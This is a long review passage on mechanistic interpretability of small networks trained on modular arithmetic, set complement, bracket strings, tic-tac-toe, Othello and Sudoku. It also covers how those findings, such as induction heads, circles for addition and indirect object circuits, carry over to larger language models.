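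For other tasks, the right relabelling is harder to spot. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, the numbers 2, 6 and 5 are the second, third and fifth powers of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and so gives the fifth power, which is 5. Labelling each number by its exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition, and in these labels only a few frequencies remain.

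One can also look for circles without choosing coordinates. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses persistent homology, which relies only on the distances between points, to measure loops in networks trained on modular addition. The pattern recurred in transformers for n = 113 and n = 149 at every training-set size tested. In MLPs with n = 113, the total strength of the loops in the embeddings rose clearly for the larger training sets but only modestly for the smallest.

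### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks with one hidden layer, using constant attention, ordinary attention and two designs without attention.

Their argument starts from the two waves that feed each MLP unit. Write θₐ and θ_b for the angles of the two inputs. If the waves have the same phase φ, the unit receives

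cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

For any φ, the result depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of the two embeddings added together, which the pizza algorithm uses, and they fill a disc. If the phases differ, the units depend on four numbers instead of two, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. In a true clock algorithm, the points would already form a circle at this stage, with one position for each value of a + b.

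The phases match when a unit responds most strongly to pairs with a = b. This was the usual pattern in both kinds of transformer, with nearly identical distributions. A design that added the embeddings directly gave similar results, but one that placed them side by side produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined one circle in each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and a pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the MLP's input. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

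This is strong evidence against the claim that attention does the multiplying in the clock networks, because the MLP would then receive a circle rather than a disc. It is weaker evidence that the clock and pizza networks are the same in every respect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that activity in the clock networks also depends on the distance between the inputs, as in the pizza network. But Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than distance, and found 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Removing all but one circle also affected the two networks differently.

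The disagreement is partly about what counts as one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their method to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a list or a queue. At that level of detail, one description covers both kinds of network. But predicting which sums a network will get wrong after it loses a circle still requires knowing which kind it is.

The 703 networks also cover random seeds more thoroughly than they cover training conditions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list one learning rate and one weight-decay setting for each type of attention, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported sharp changes between the algorithms as they varied network width and attention strength. Some of their networks had embeddings that did not form circles. A solution that appears for nearly every seed under one set of conditions may therefore be rare under another.

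## How trained copies fail

Zsámboki and colleagues varied almost everything in their search on the set complement task, whereas the 703 networks trained on modular addition mostly shared their training settings. They drew 260 configurations at random, each with its own number of tokens v (at most 33), training sequence length s (at most 17) and network dimensions. Every configuration had at least the v − 1 dimensions that the task requires. For each one, they trained 1,000 networks with different learning rates, weight decay and other settings, for up to ten million steps.

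The test sequences continued until only one token was free, so most networks had to handle longer sequences than they had trained on. But the rule for choosing v and s implies that about a quarter of the configurations needed no extra length, and half needed at most two extra tokens.

### Legal choices with uneven probabilities

Zsámboki and colleagues scored the networks with three measures. The illegal token rate is the share of inputs on which the network's top choice is a taken token. The illegal token probability and the total variation distance are stricter because they use the whole output. The total variation distance equals the illegal token probability plus any probability that free tokens receive above their fair share.

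For example, after the moves 5, 1, 9 on a tic-tac-toe board, each free square's fair share is 16.7%. Suppose a network gives square 2 a probability of 26%, the other five free squares 14% each, and the three taken squares 4% in total. Its top choice is legal, so this input adds nothing to the illegal token rate. The illegal token probability is 4%. The total variation distance is 13.3%, the sum of that 4% and the 9.3 points by which square 2 exceeds its fair share.

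In every configuration, the best network had an illegal token rate below 0.05%. Matching the uniform distribution was much harder.

Attention dilution explains part of the difference. The symmetrical hand-built model with K = 5 always ranks a free square first, even late in the game, when most of its probability is on taken squares. When a network is trained on short sequences, increasing K lowers the loss only slightly, because K = 5 already keeps the probability of illegal tokens below 2% for two moves.

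The published scores hide this pattern because they average over all lengths. For the K = 5 model, the average probability of an illegal token would be 30%, which is much too high for the first few moves and much too low for the last.

The scores also cover only the best network, the best 1% and the best 10% of each thousand. Zsámboki and colleagues ranked the networks by their results on the long sequences, which a developer with only short games could not do. The search shows what a good training run can achieve, but it does not measure how often an ordinary run fails.

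### Noise from sampled targets

When a model trains on randomly drawn moves, learning to give all legal moves equal probability is harder than learning which moves are legal. Taken tokens are never the answer, so every example lowers their logits. A free token's logit rises when that token is drawn and falls when another is drawn, and these changes have to balance out over many examples.

Suppose that m tokens are free and the network gives one of them a probability 10% above the correct 1/m. On average, a training example corrects this by lowering the token's logit in proportion to 0.1/m, but the push from a single example varies with a standard deviation of about √(m − 1)/m. Averaging this noise down to the size of the correction takes about 100(m − 1) examples, which is 700 when eight tokens are free and 3,100 when 32 are. Short sequences leave the most tokens free, so a network that trains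 only on them gets the noisiest examples.

This noise keeps the weights moving around a good solution instead of settling on it. Averaging the weights from many training steps cancels much of this movement, but a plain running average still includes weights from before the network became good.

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, correct for this with a method called BEMA (bias-corrected exponential moving average). At each step, it does two calculations:

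- new average = (1 − β) × old average + β × current weights
- weights to use = new average + α × (current weights − initial weights)

The second line moves the average further in the direction that training has taken so far. Both α and β shrink as training goes on. At step n, α is (ρ + n)^−η and β is (ρ + n)^−κ, where the developer chooses ρ, κ and η. Block and Zhang illustrate the method with a simulated point that drifts towards a target while random noise disturbs it. The point kept jumping, the plain average approached the target slowly, and the corrected average reached it fastest.

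BEMA improved the results on long sequences in the set complement search. Each network used one random choice of ρ, κ and η, so the benefit did not depend on careful tuning. In the February 2026 version of the study, Zsámboki and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of nested brackets. BEMA helped more with more bracket types, which fits the noise explanation because more types mean more possible next tokens.

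The bracket networks also predicted probabilities poorly. Their total variation distance was larger when the maximum nesting depth was small, probably because they gave the end token the wrong probability. Yet networks that normalised both the inputs and the outputs of their layers could reliably distinguish complete strings from incomplete ones.

### When dropout helps

Dropout sets random entries of a network's internal vectors to zero during training, so the network has to get short sequences right using only part of its capacity. Zsámboki and colleagues expected this to counteract dilution. They reasoned that when the full capacity is active again, the separate effects add up to larger gaps between free and taken tokens.

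However, most implementations of dropout scale up the remaining entries during training to keep the total the same on average. With these implementations, restoring the missing entries does not enlarge the gap. Dropout could still help, because the gap has to be large enough even when an unlucky choice of entries is missing.

In the search, half of the networks had no dropout on their embeddings and the rest had rates of up to 50%, for an average of 12.5%. The average among the best networks was often higher when both the test sequences were much longer than the training sequences and the embeddings had many more dimensions than the minimum. Dropout elsewhere had a weaker effect. (The paper's text mentions "increased embedding dimension" here, but its graph shows dropout rates.) Spare dimensions matter because a network with exactly v − 1 embedding dimensions can't solve the task when some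 are missing.

To counter dilution, the 2026 version normalised the attention output instead of using dropout. Normalisation greatly improved results on longer sequences in networks with the minimum number of dimensions, on boards of 9, 16 and 25 tokens. BEMA improved the best of these networks further.

### The Othello test

To test BEMA and dropout on a harder game, Zsámboki and colleagues trained 100 larger transformers to predict the legal moves in Othello, which has up to 60 moves per game. Each network saw only the first s moves of ten million random games, with s between 15 and 59, and then had to continue games to the end.

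They saved 100 averaged versions of each network, one for every combination of ten values of κ and ten of η. On average, the ten best versions were clearly better than the network without averaging. The average over all 100 was worse, because the versions with κ = 0.1 or 0.2 did badly. Values of κ from 0.4 to 0.9 worked well with values of η from 0.5 to 0.8.

A small κ brings little benefit because the average then covers very few steps. Training lasted about 39,000 steps, with ρ = 10. With κ = 0.1, the formula gives a β that is still about 0.35 at the end of training, so the average covered only about the last three steps. With κ = 0.5, it covered about the last 200.

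A small κ may also do harm, because the average is then so short that it has almost no lag to correct. With η = 0.1, the correction pushes the weights past their current values by about 35% of the distance they have moved since the start. But this overshoot should also occur with larger values of κ, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Dropout gave no significant improvement in Othello. Zsámboki and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had too few spare dimensions, but they didn't test this. For games that continued more than 20 moves beyond the training length, the total variation distance seemed to follow a power law in the number of extra moves.

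### Doubled letters

The failures so far occur on sequences longer than those in training. A network can also fail on inputs that are rare in its training data.

One researcher trained three small attention-only transformers on 24-letter sequences, each a random block of six letters repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. Each network had four heads per layer. The first had one layer and the second had two. The third had one layer, but its keys included information about the previous token, which let a single layer find an earlier occurrence of a letter and copy what came next.

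The researcher interpreted the networks using a number that summarizes the eigenvalues of their weight tables. This number is near +1 if a part of the network raises the score of the letter it reads and near −1 if it lowers that score. It was close to −1 for the direct path in all three networks, so that path made each network less likely to repeat the current letter. The direct path of the hand-built free-square model does the same.

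This is always right for free squares, because no square appears twice, but only usually right for the repeated letters. After the first block, the next letter is always one of the six in the block. The current letter follows itself about once in 26 times, while each of the other five comes next about once in five.

This reading of the weights suggested that blocks such as AABBCC would cause trouble, and they did.

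| | One layer, modified keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on random sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Loss on sequences with doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |

(Even a perfect network would have a loss of 0.7 to 0.8, because the first block is unpredictable.)

Blocks of three doubled letters belong to the training distribution, but they make up only about one in 17,600 random blocks. Their higher loss raises the average by less than 0.0001, so they would have little effect on training or on the results of an ordinary test.

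The same two networks differed much more on sequences outside the training distribution. The researcher gave them two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations. The attention patterns suggested that the two-layer network would go back to the first block and the one-layer network would repeat the second.

| Continuation | One layer, modified keys | Two layers |
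|---|---|---|
| First block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a typical probability of 48% for each correct letter, and a loss of 6.42 to 0.16%. The prediction was clearly right for the two-layer network, but the one-layer network had only a weak preference of the kind predicted. With only one copy of each design, the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from the random start.

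### Three rules behind 99% accuracy

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of difference in 270 transformers that classified strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings that followed this pattern.

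Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as a counting rule would, and another rejected most of them, as a nesting rule would.

A third group of networks rejected a string only if its first bracket was a closing one. This rule gives the right answer for about 55% of the new strings. On ordinary strings, it would wrongly accept half of the strings that should be rejected, so these networks could not have been using it there.

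Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up in the third group. Many of the one-layer networks that eventually learned to count had behaved the same way for part of their training. Li and colleagues think the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it on ordinary strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay apparently removes the rule.

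One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either that rule or the counting rule, depending on the settings and on chance. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones.

The attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would follow. In some networks, a head attended to brackets according to their depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

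The heads' attention pattern was a useful sign that a network followed the nesting rule, but the heads were not always what made it do so. When Li and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with uniform attention, they found that some heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. Also, 23% of the heads that tracked depth on ordinary strings no longer did so reliably on the new strings.

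### Winning boards and misleading boards

Lopes and colleagues trained transformers on 76 tic-tac-toe boards. These models could also have learned different rules, because simple counts of marks partly predicted the winner. Their accuracy was 80.9% on ordinary test boards and 60.5% on boards where the counts were misleading.

The 80.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always answered "X wins" would score about 65% on the full set. X wins on about 65.3% of the 958 possible final boards, according to OpenML, a public archive of datasets.

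The transformers' two scores are averages over ten copies, which differed widely. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on the ordinary boards and 17 on the misleading ones. Some copies must therefore have relied on the clue much more than others, although all ten were trained on the same boards.

By contrast, all ten copies of the alternative architecture that Lopes and colleagues designed got the same scores. Each scored 98.19% on the 882 ordinary boards (16 mistakes) and 94.64% on the 224 misleading ones (12 mistakes). These identical error counts suggest that the copies shared a wrong rule.

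Tic-tac-toe has exactly 16 drawn final boards. If the training set contained no draws, the rules "X has a line" and "O has no line" would agree on every training board and disagree only on the 16 draws. The 12 mistakes are consistent with this explanation. Under rotation and reflection, the draws form groups of 8, 4 and 4, and all the boards in a group have the same counts, so a test set chosen by those counts could include exactly 12 draws. A list of the misclassified boards would show whether the explanation is right.

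### Using size instead of the sign

Lopes and colleagues also compared hand-built and trained networks on sums such as 12 + 3 − 5. In their hand-built network, each number attends to the sign before it. If the sign is a minus, a gate in the MLP opens and copies the number into a spare slot. The output is the sum of all the numbers minus twice the total in the spare slot. In this example, that gives 20 − 2 × 5 = 10.

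Lopes and colleagues trained 600 networks of the same size, in 12 variants with 50 seeds each, and none learned this method. Most variants trained on numbers up to 100, and the final test used numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. In two of the variants below, they fixed the attention weights at values that pick out the right sign.

| Network | Median error, small numbers | Median error, large numbers |
|---|---|---|
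| Hand-built | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 15.5 | 5,977 |
| Attention fixed | 6.2 | 11,817 |
| Attention fixed and its output amplified | 1.8 | 11,916 |

The two variants with fixed attention did better than ordinary training on small numbers and worse on large ones. They had learned to use a number's size, instead of its sign, as the cue for what to do with it. A developer who tested only on small numbers would have chosen the variant with the largest error on large ones.

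Other variants failed because their gates were almost fully open or fully shut. At those extremes, a slight change to a weight barely affects the output, so gradient descent gets almost no signal. One variant still had a median error of 2,306 on large numbers even though the second half of its training included numbers up to 5,000, so unfamiliar numbers are not the only problem.

Lopes and colleagues call this kind of failure a "structural inevitability" for ordinary transformers. Their evidence is too narrow to support this claim, since their networks had six dimensions and were trained for only 2,000 steps.

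### Which failures are predictable

When the list of possible inputs is short enough, running all of them finds rare failures without any theory. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports such a check on GPT-2, an older language model. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence that mentions two people, and the model has to complete it with the right name. On about 9 million prompts, the medium-sized version preferred the wrong name in 0.044% of cases and the large version in 0.064%. Both models' accuracy rounds to 100%, although each made thousands of mistakes.

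A hand-built solution lets researchers predict failures that follow from the architecture. The formula for the free-square model shows, before training, that the model's probabilities will get worse as the game goes on. It also suggests a remedy, which is to normalise the attention output.

The hand-built model does not predict that free squares will get unequal probabilities, because its designer can give them equal scores. Its total variation distance therefore equals its illegal token probability. In a trained network, any difference between the two is an error that the construction did not predict. Zsámboki and colleagues recorded both measures, so their data could show how much of the total error comes from each source.

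Hand-built solutions also do little to help predict shortcuts. The win detector with eight MLP units would make no mistakes on the misleading tic-tac-toe boards. Lopes and colleagues found those boards by looking for accidental patterns in the training data, without examining any network. The trouble with doubled letters, however, was discovered from the weights of the trained networks.

Predictions based on a simplified version of a trained network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines this in transformers trained on nested brackets and on code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals better on ordinary inputs than on systematically different ones. In some cases only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and in others only the simplified version did. A simplified version can therefore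 suggest which inputs to test, but the test has to use the original network.

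## What small games show about larger models

If training produces a mechanism in a small network, it could produce the same mechanism in a larger one. This becomes likely if the mechanism reappears with other seeds, sizes and training data. Researchers still have to look inside a particular large model to know that the mechanism is there. They have done this for several findings from small networks, and some held up better than others.

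### Reading the board from an Othello network

Othello falls between tic-tac-toe and language. The board has 64 squares, and one move can flip pieces far away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters, on games of random legal moves. Like AlphaToe, it received only the list of moves and learned to predict which moves were legal.

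To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with only 1.7% for probes with a hidden layer. This suggested that the network stored the board in a form that a weighted sum could not read accurately, which would make networks much harder to interpret.

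A probe with a hidden layer might compute part of the answer itself, but the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so it was not computing the whole answer. Li's team also changed the residual stream until the probe decoded a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have reached it.

Nanda found a simpler explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. One MLP neuron responded to a white piece on one square and a black piece on another, but the colours swapped with every move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so whether a piece belongs to the player about to move is more useful to record than its colour. When Nanda relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were almost perfectly accurate.

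The relabelling helps because a piece's colour is the product of two values. The first is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Their product is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add the two values but not multiply them, whereas a hidden layer can do both.

Editing the board also became easier. In several examples, reversing one coordinate of the residual stream was enough to make the network treat a piece as the other player's. Nanda calls this the weakest part of the work because it consisted only of case studies and needed some tuning.

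Probe accuracy can exaggerate how much of the game a network computes. Many Othello pieces still belong to whoever played them, so a probe can label these correctly without any information about flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with baselines that use which squares each player has played on, and how recently, but never calculate flips. It concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

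The training data matter too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of whether its internal board was coherent, but one trained on human championship games failed them. Random play probably reaches many positions that good players avoid, so a network has to learn the rules to predict the moves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of "world model". A network has one in the weak sense if a probe can read the state of the world from it, and in the strong sense if the representation is also coherent, affects the output and works in new situations. The model trained on random games has a world model in the strong sense, but most of the evidence about language models supports only the weak sense.

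It is risky to generalise from Othello to language. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses how the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and connected this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. The paper accepts that Othello-GPT uses information about the board, but argues that calling this a world model does not by itself justify wider claims about understanding. The Othello experiment showed that training on sequences can produce such a representation, but it did not show whether a given language model has one for a given subject.

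### One algorithm or many local rules?

The probes show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how the network computes that representation. In 2024, researchers who examined the network concluded that it probably combines many local rules instead of following one short algorithm. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's estimate of who holds B4, C4 and D4 towards one player. This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it.

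The model's last step, working out the legal moves from the board, also looked like a collection of rules. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, and there are 1,036 possible patterns of this kind. The researchers found MLP neurons that each respond to patterns that make one particular move legal. In three of the eight layers, such neurons detected 75% of the patterns almost perfectly.

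One reply is that any parallel computation looks like this up close. A fast adding circuit consists of simple logical operations, none of which resembles an algorithm for addition. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves becomes a long series of local checks when a processor runs it. In the eight-unit win detector for tic-tac-toe, each unit checks a single line, but the whole is clearly an algorithm because one short instruction generates all eight checks. On this view, the question is whether a short description also generates the rules in Othello-GPT.

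The architecture may also rule out updating the board after every move, as a person would, because that takes up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers. The network can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and the early layers at the next position have no access to it. Making estimates early and correcting them in later layers may therefore be a sensible use of eight layers.

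The reply doesn't explain why some rules misfire, which wouldn't happen in an exact parallel algorithm. The neurons also don't yet provide a full explanation. In a later experiment, a researcher assigned neurons to rules for flipping pieces and disabled all the other neurons in a layer. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than disabling every neuron. This is mild evidence against single neurons carrying out the rules, but the experiment covered only one type of rule.

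Othello-GPT's errors might help settle the matter, but they have more than one cause. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those after a player had passed. The move list doesn't record passes, so some of these errors may come from missing information rather than a faulty rule.

### Two games in one network

Othello-GPT had to learn one set of rules, whereas a language model learns from text about many subjects. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) took a step in that direction by training eight-layer transformers on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost pieces of a trapped line. The same opening moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

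The network's internal boards for the two games were related. Chawla and colleagues trained probes on one game and used their directions to edit the network's board in the other, which worked nearly as well as using probes trained on that other game. They also tried a version of Othello with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

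A small circuit handled the squares on which the two games disagree. An MLP in the fourth layer marked these squares, and an attention head in the fifth passed the information on. The researchers steered this circuit on openings that were legal in both games and measured how the model split probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the other game. Ordinary Othello's share was 48% without steering. Steering one way raised it to 68%, and steering the other way lowered it to 1%.

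Ordinary tests would hardly reveal this circuit. Disabling it only lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

A third game, in which players delete trapped pieces instead of flipping them, led to a different arrangement. After about 12 moves, random games of this variant are almost never legal in ordinary Othello. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, it treated them as ordinary Othello. A probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while one for the variant's board was 67% accurate. Both arrangements are possible, but the study can't show how common they are, because it used one architecture, equal amounts of each game and a single random seed.

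### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow's eight-layer Sudoku network learned from worked solutions, including wrong guesses and the steps that undo them. It completes 97.5% of new puzzles. The researchers first used linear probes to look for each cell's digit in the network's activations, as the Othello work would suggest, but the probes were right only about 80% of the time.

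They then probed for whether a given digit appears anywhere in a given row, column or box, and these probes were perfect from the middle layers on. The rules require this information. If row 2, column 6 and the box where they meet all lack a 7, a 7 can go in the cell they share. But if all three contain a 7, that cell may still be empty. A linear probe can therefore read the possible digits for a cell from this information, but not always the digit already there.

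Part of the mechanism behaves like the hand-built free-square model, although nobody has compared its weights with the hand-built tables. Some attention heads gather the digits already used in a row, column or box, lower their scores and raise the scores of the missing digits. When Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these heads one at a time, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 logits in the region each head covered and fell slightly in a comparable region.

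The final MLP then determines which cell to fill. It has 91 neurons that detect cells with only one remaining candidate, one or two for each of the 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3. Earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron doesn't have to favor one. Disabling a cell's neurons lowered the probability of the correct move there by 59 percentage points and hardly affected other forced moves on the same board.

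Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one architecture on one type of puzzle, so other networks may organise the board differently. But for both Othello and Sudoku, linear probes were about 80% accurate when trained on the labels a person would most naturally choose, and nearly perfect when trained on better ones. Nobody has a complete list of the right labels for a language model, so a mediocre probe there may likewise mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

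### Two heads in a toy model, 26 in GPT-2

The sentence "When John and Mary went out, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting that name indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that John appears twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the remaining name.

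*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to three names between two markers. The correct answer after "John Mary John" is Mary, and after "John Mary Mary" it is John. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models had eight dimensions and no MLP.

A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Algebra shows why, at least for a head that treats all names alike. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be its attention weights on the three names. Attention must raise a name's score, or the four absent names would score higher. Choosing Mary after "John, Mary, John" requires w₂ > w₁ + w₃, and choosing John after "John, Mary, Mary" requires w₁ > w₂ + w₃. Adding these gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible because attention weights can't be negative.

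Two heads can solve the task with fixed attention. The first attends equally to the first two names and raises each one's score by 6. The second attends to the third name and lowers its score by 12. The repeated name ends at −6, the absent names at 0, and the other name, which is the right answer, at 6. This gives the right answer a probability of about 99%.

Adhikari's trained two-head model solved all 60 sequences, and its first head worked as in this construction. On average, the second head gave half its attention to the third name and most of the rest to whichever earlier name the third did not repeat. Adhikari concludes that this head combines position with context. But in a one-layer model, the third name can't affect how attention divides between the first two, because the query always comes from the same marker. The averages would make sense if the head attends much more to some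 names than to others, so the model's method may depend on its six names. The perfect score can't rule this out, because training included all 60 sequences.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because the models learn many tasks at once. The Othello variants give this view some support, since training on a second game led to an extra circuit for choosing between the two games' rules.

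But the small task is also much easier than GPT-2's. Its names always appear in the same places, and the two-head construction above would fail if the repeated name moved by one place. The answer is also always one of six names. GPT-2 has to find names anywhere in a sentence and predict that a name comes next. The toy experiment removed the other tasks and most of the difficulty at the same time, so it can't show which of these two changes accounts for the size of GPT-2's circuit.

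Another of Adhikari's models suggests that training on a single task doesn't guarantee the simplest circuit. It had two layers with one head each. The heads could have worked independently, using the same method as the two-head model, but the second head depended on the first. When Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Training one small model on this task alone with varied sentences, and another on several tasks with fixed sentences, would help separate the two explanations.

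### Induction heads

Induction heads, which predict whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, are a finding from toy models that carried over to larger ones. Researchers first worked out the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

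The researchers found that induction heads formed suddenly, early in training, in every model with more than one layer. As the heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed neither change unless the researchers modified the keys to include information about the previous token. In the largest model, some of the heads that copied random sequences could also match a phrase with its translation in another language.

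Large models also contain heads with the same copying behaviour, but it is harder to establish how much these heads help the models use earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the heads in small models, the models benefited less from earlier text. They did not run this test on their largest models, where they rated the evidence as medium and mostly correlational.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran such tests on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show. Some heads score highly as both types, so they disabled each type while leaving the top heads of the other type in place.

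In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, but disabling function vector heads lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects, so an experiment on that model alone would have been misleading about the larger ones.

The two studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads did matter more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. They also found that many function vector heads start training as induction heads, but never the reverse. Learning the simpler induction mechanism may help the model learn the more complex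 function vector mechanism.

### How language models add

Small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as points on circles, and researchers have since found circles in language models also. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent a number as a helix, which combines positions on several circles with a coordinate that grows with the number. In one model, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for their sum, and later layers use this helix to produce the answer.

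The paper concludes that the models use the clock algorithm, because computing a helix for the answer is the central step of that algorithm. But in small networks, the pizza algorithm also ends with the answer's position on a circle. Finding the answer's helix is therefore good evidence that the models represent the answer this way, but weaker evidence that they compute it with the clock algorithm.

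*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, adds months with the same mechanism it uses for other additions. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. Generalizing from the toy models would also give a wrong prediction here, that the model adds months on a circle with 12 positions. Its representations of the months do form a circle, but it doesn't add on that circle.

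*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this mechanism as a set of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each circle is ambiguous alone. For example, 14 is in the same place as 4 and 24 on the circle with period 10. The circle with period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24 but not from 34, and the circle with period 50 separates 14 from 34. The paper warns that the phrase "the addition circuit" hides this collection of parallel computations.

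Individual neurons show similar patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a version of the same Llama model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some neurons tracked the last digit of the sum, while others tracked the tens digit or whether the sum was odd or even. Earlier work had found features for the last digit and the tens digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and in an 18-layer toy model.

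Researchers learned from the small networks what kind of representation to look for in a language model, and they found it. They had to study the language model itself to learn which periods it used and that it used one mechanism for both numbers and months.

### What the games leave out

On a small board, a researcher can read the tables B and D directly, partly because a network can easily have as many dimensions as tokens. Language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies how this affects the tables in a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions, trained on ordinary text and code.

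Its direct path corresponds to the table B, which has about 16.8 million entries. The embeddings and output weights that produce these entries contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each entry separately. Improving one entry changes others, and some of those changes make the predictions worse.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest entry in the row for "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who read that row as a list of what the model had learned would be wrong about its largest entry. The entry does little harm to the model's predictions because other parts of the model outweigh it.

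Turner and colleagues call such entries interference weights. To find them, they expanded the whole model into tables of direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and outputs. They then estimated how much each connection affects the predictions and, for a sample of connections, whether removing each one would raise or lower the loss. The size of a connection did not reliably indicate its usefulness. The connections with the greatest effect on the predictions were nearly always helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

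The expansion turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, but about 100 million connections were left. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, so deleting only the harmful ones would not make the model simple either. The researchers suspect they need a better way to divide the model into parts.

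Small tasks can reproduce some of this problem if the network is narrow enough. The networks of Gross and colleagues, for example, had half as many dimensions as numbers to represent. A tic-tac-toe network with dozens of dimensions for nine squares avoids the problem.

### Are toy models worth studying?

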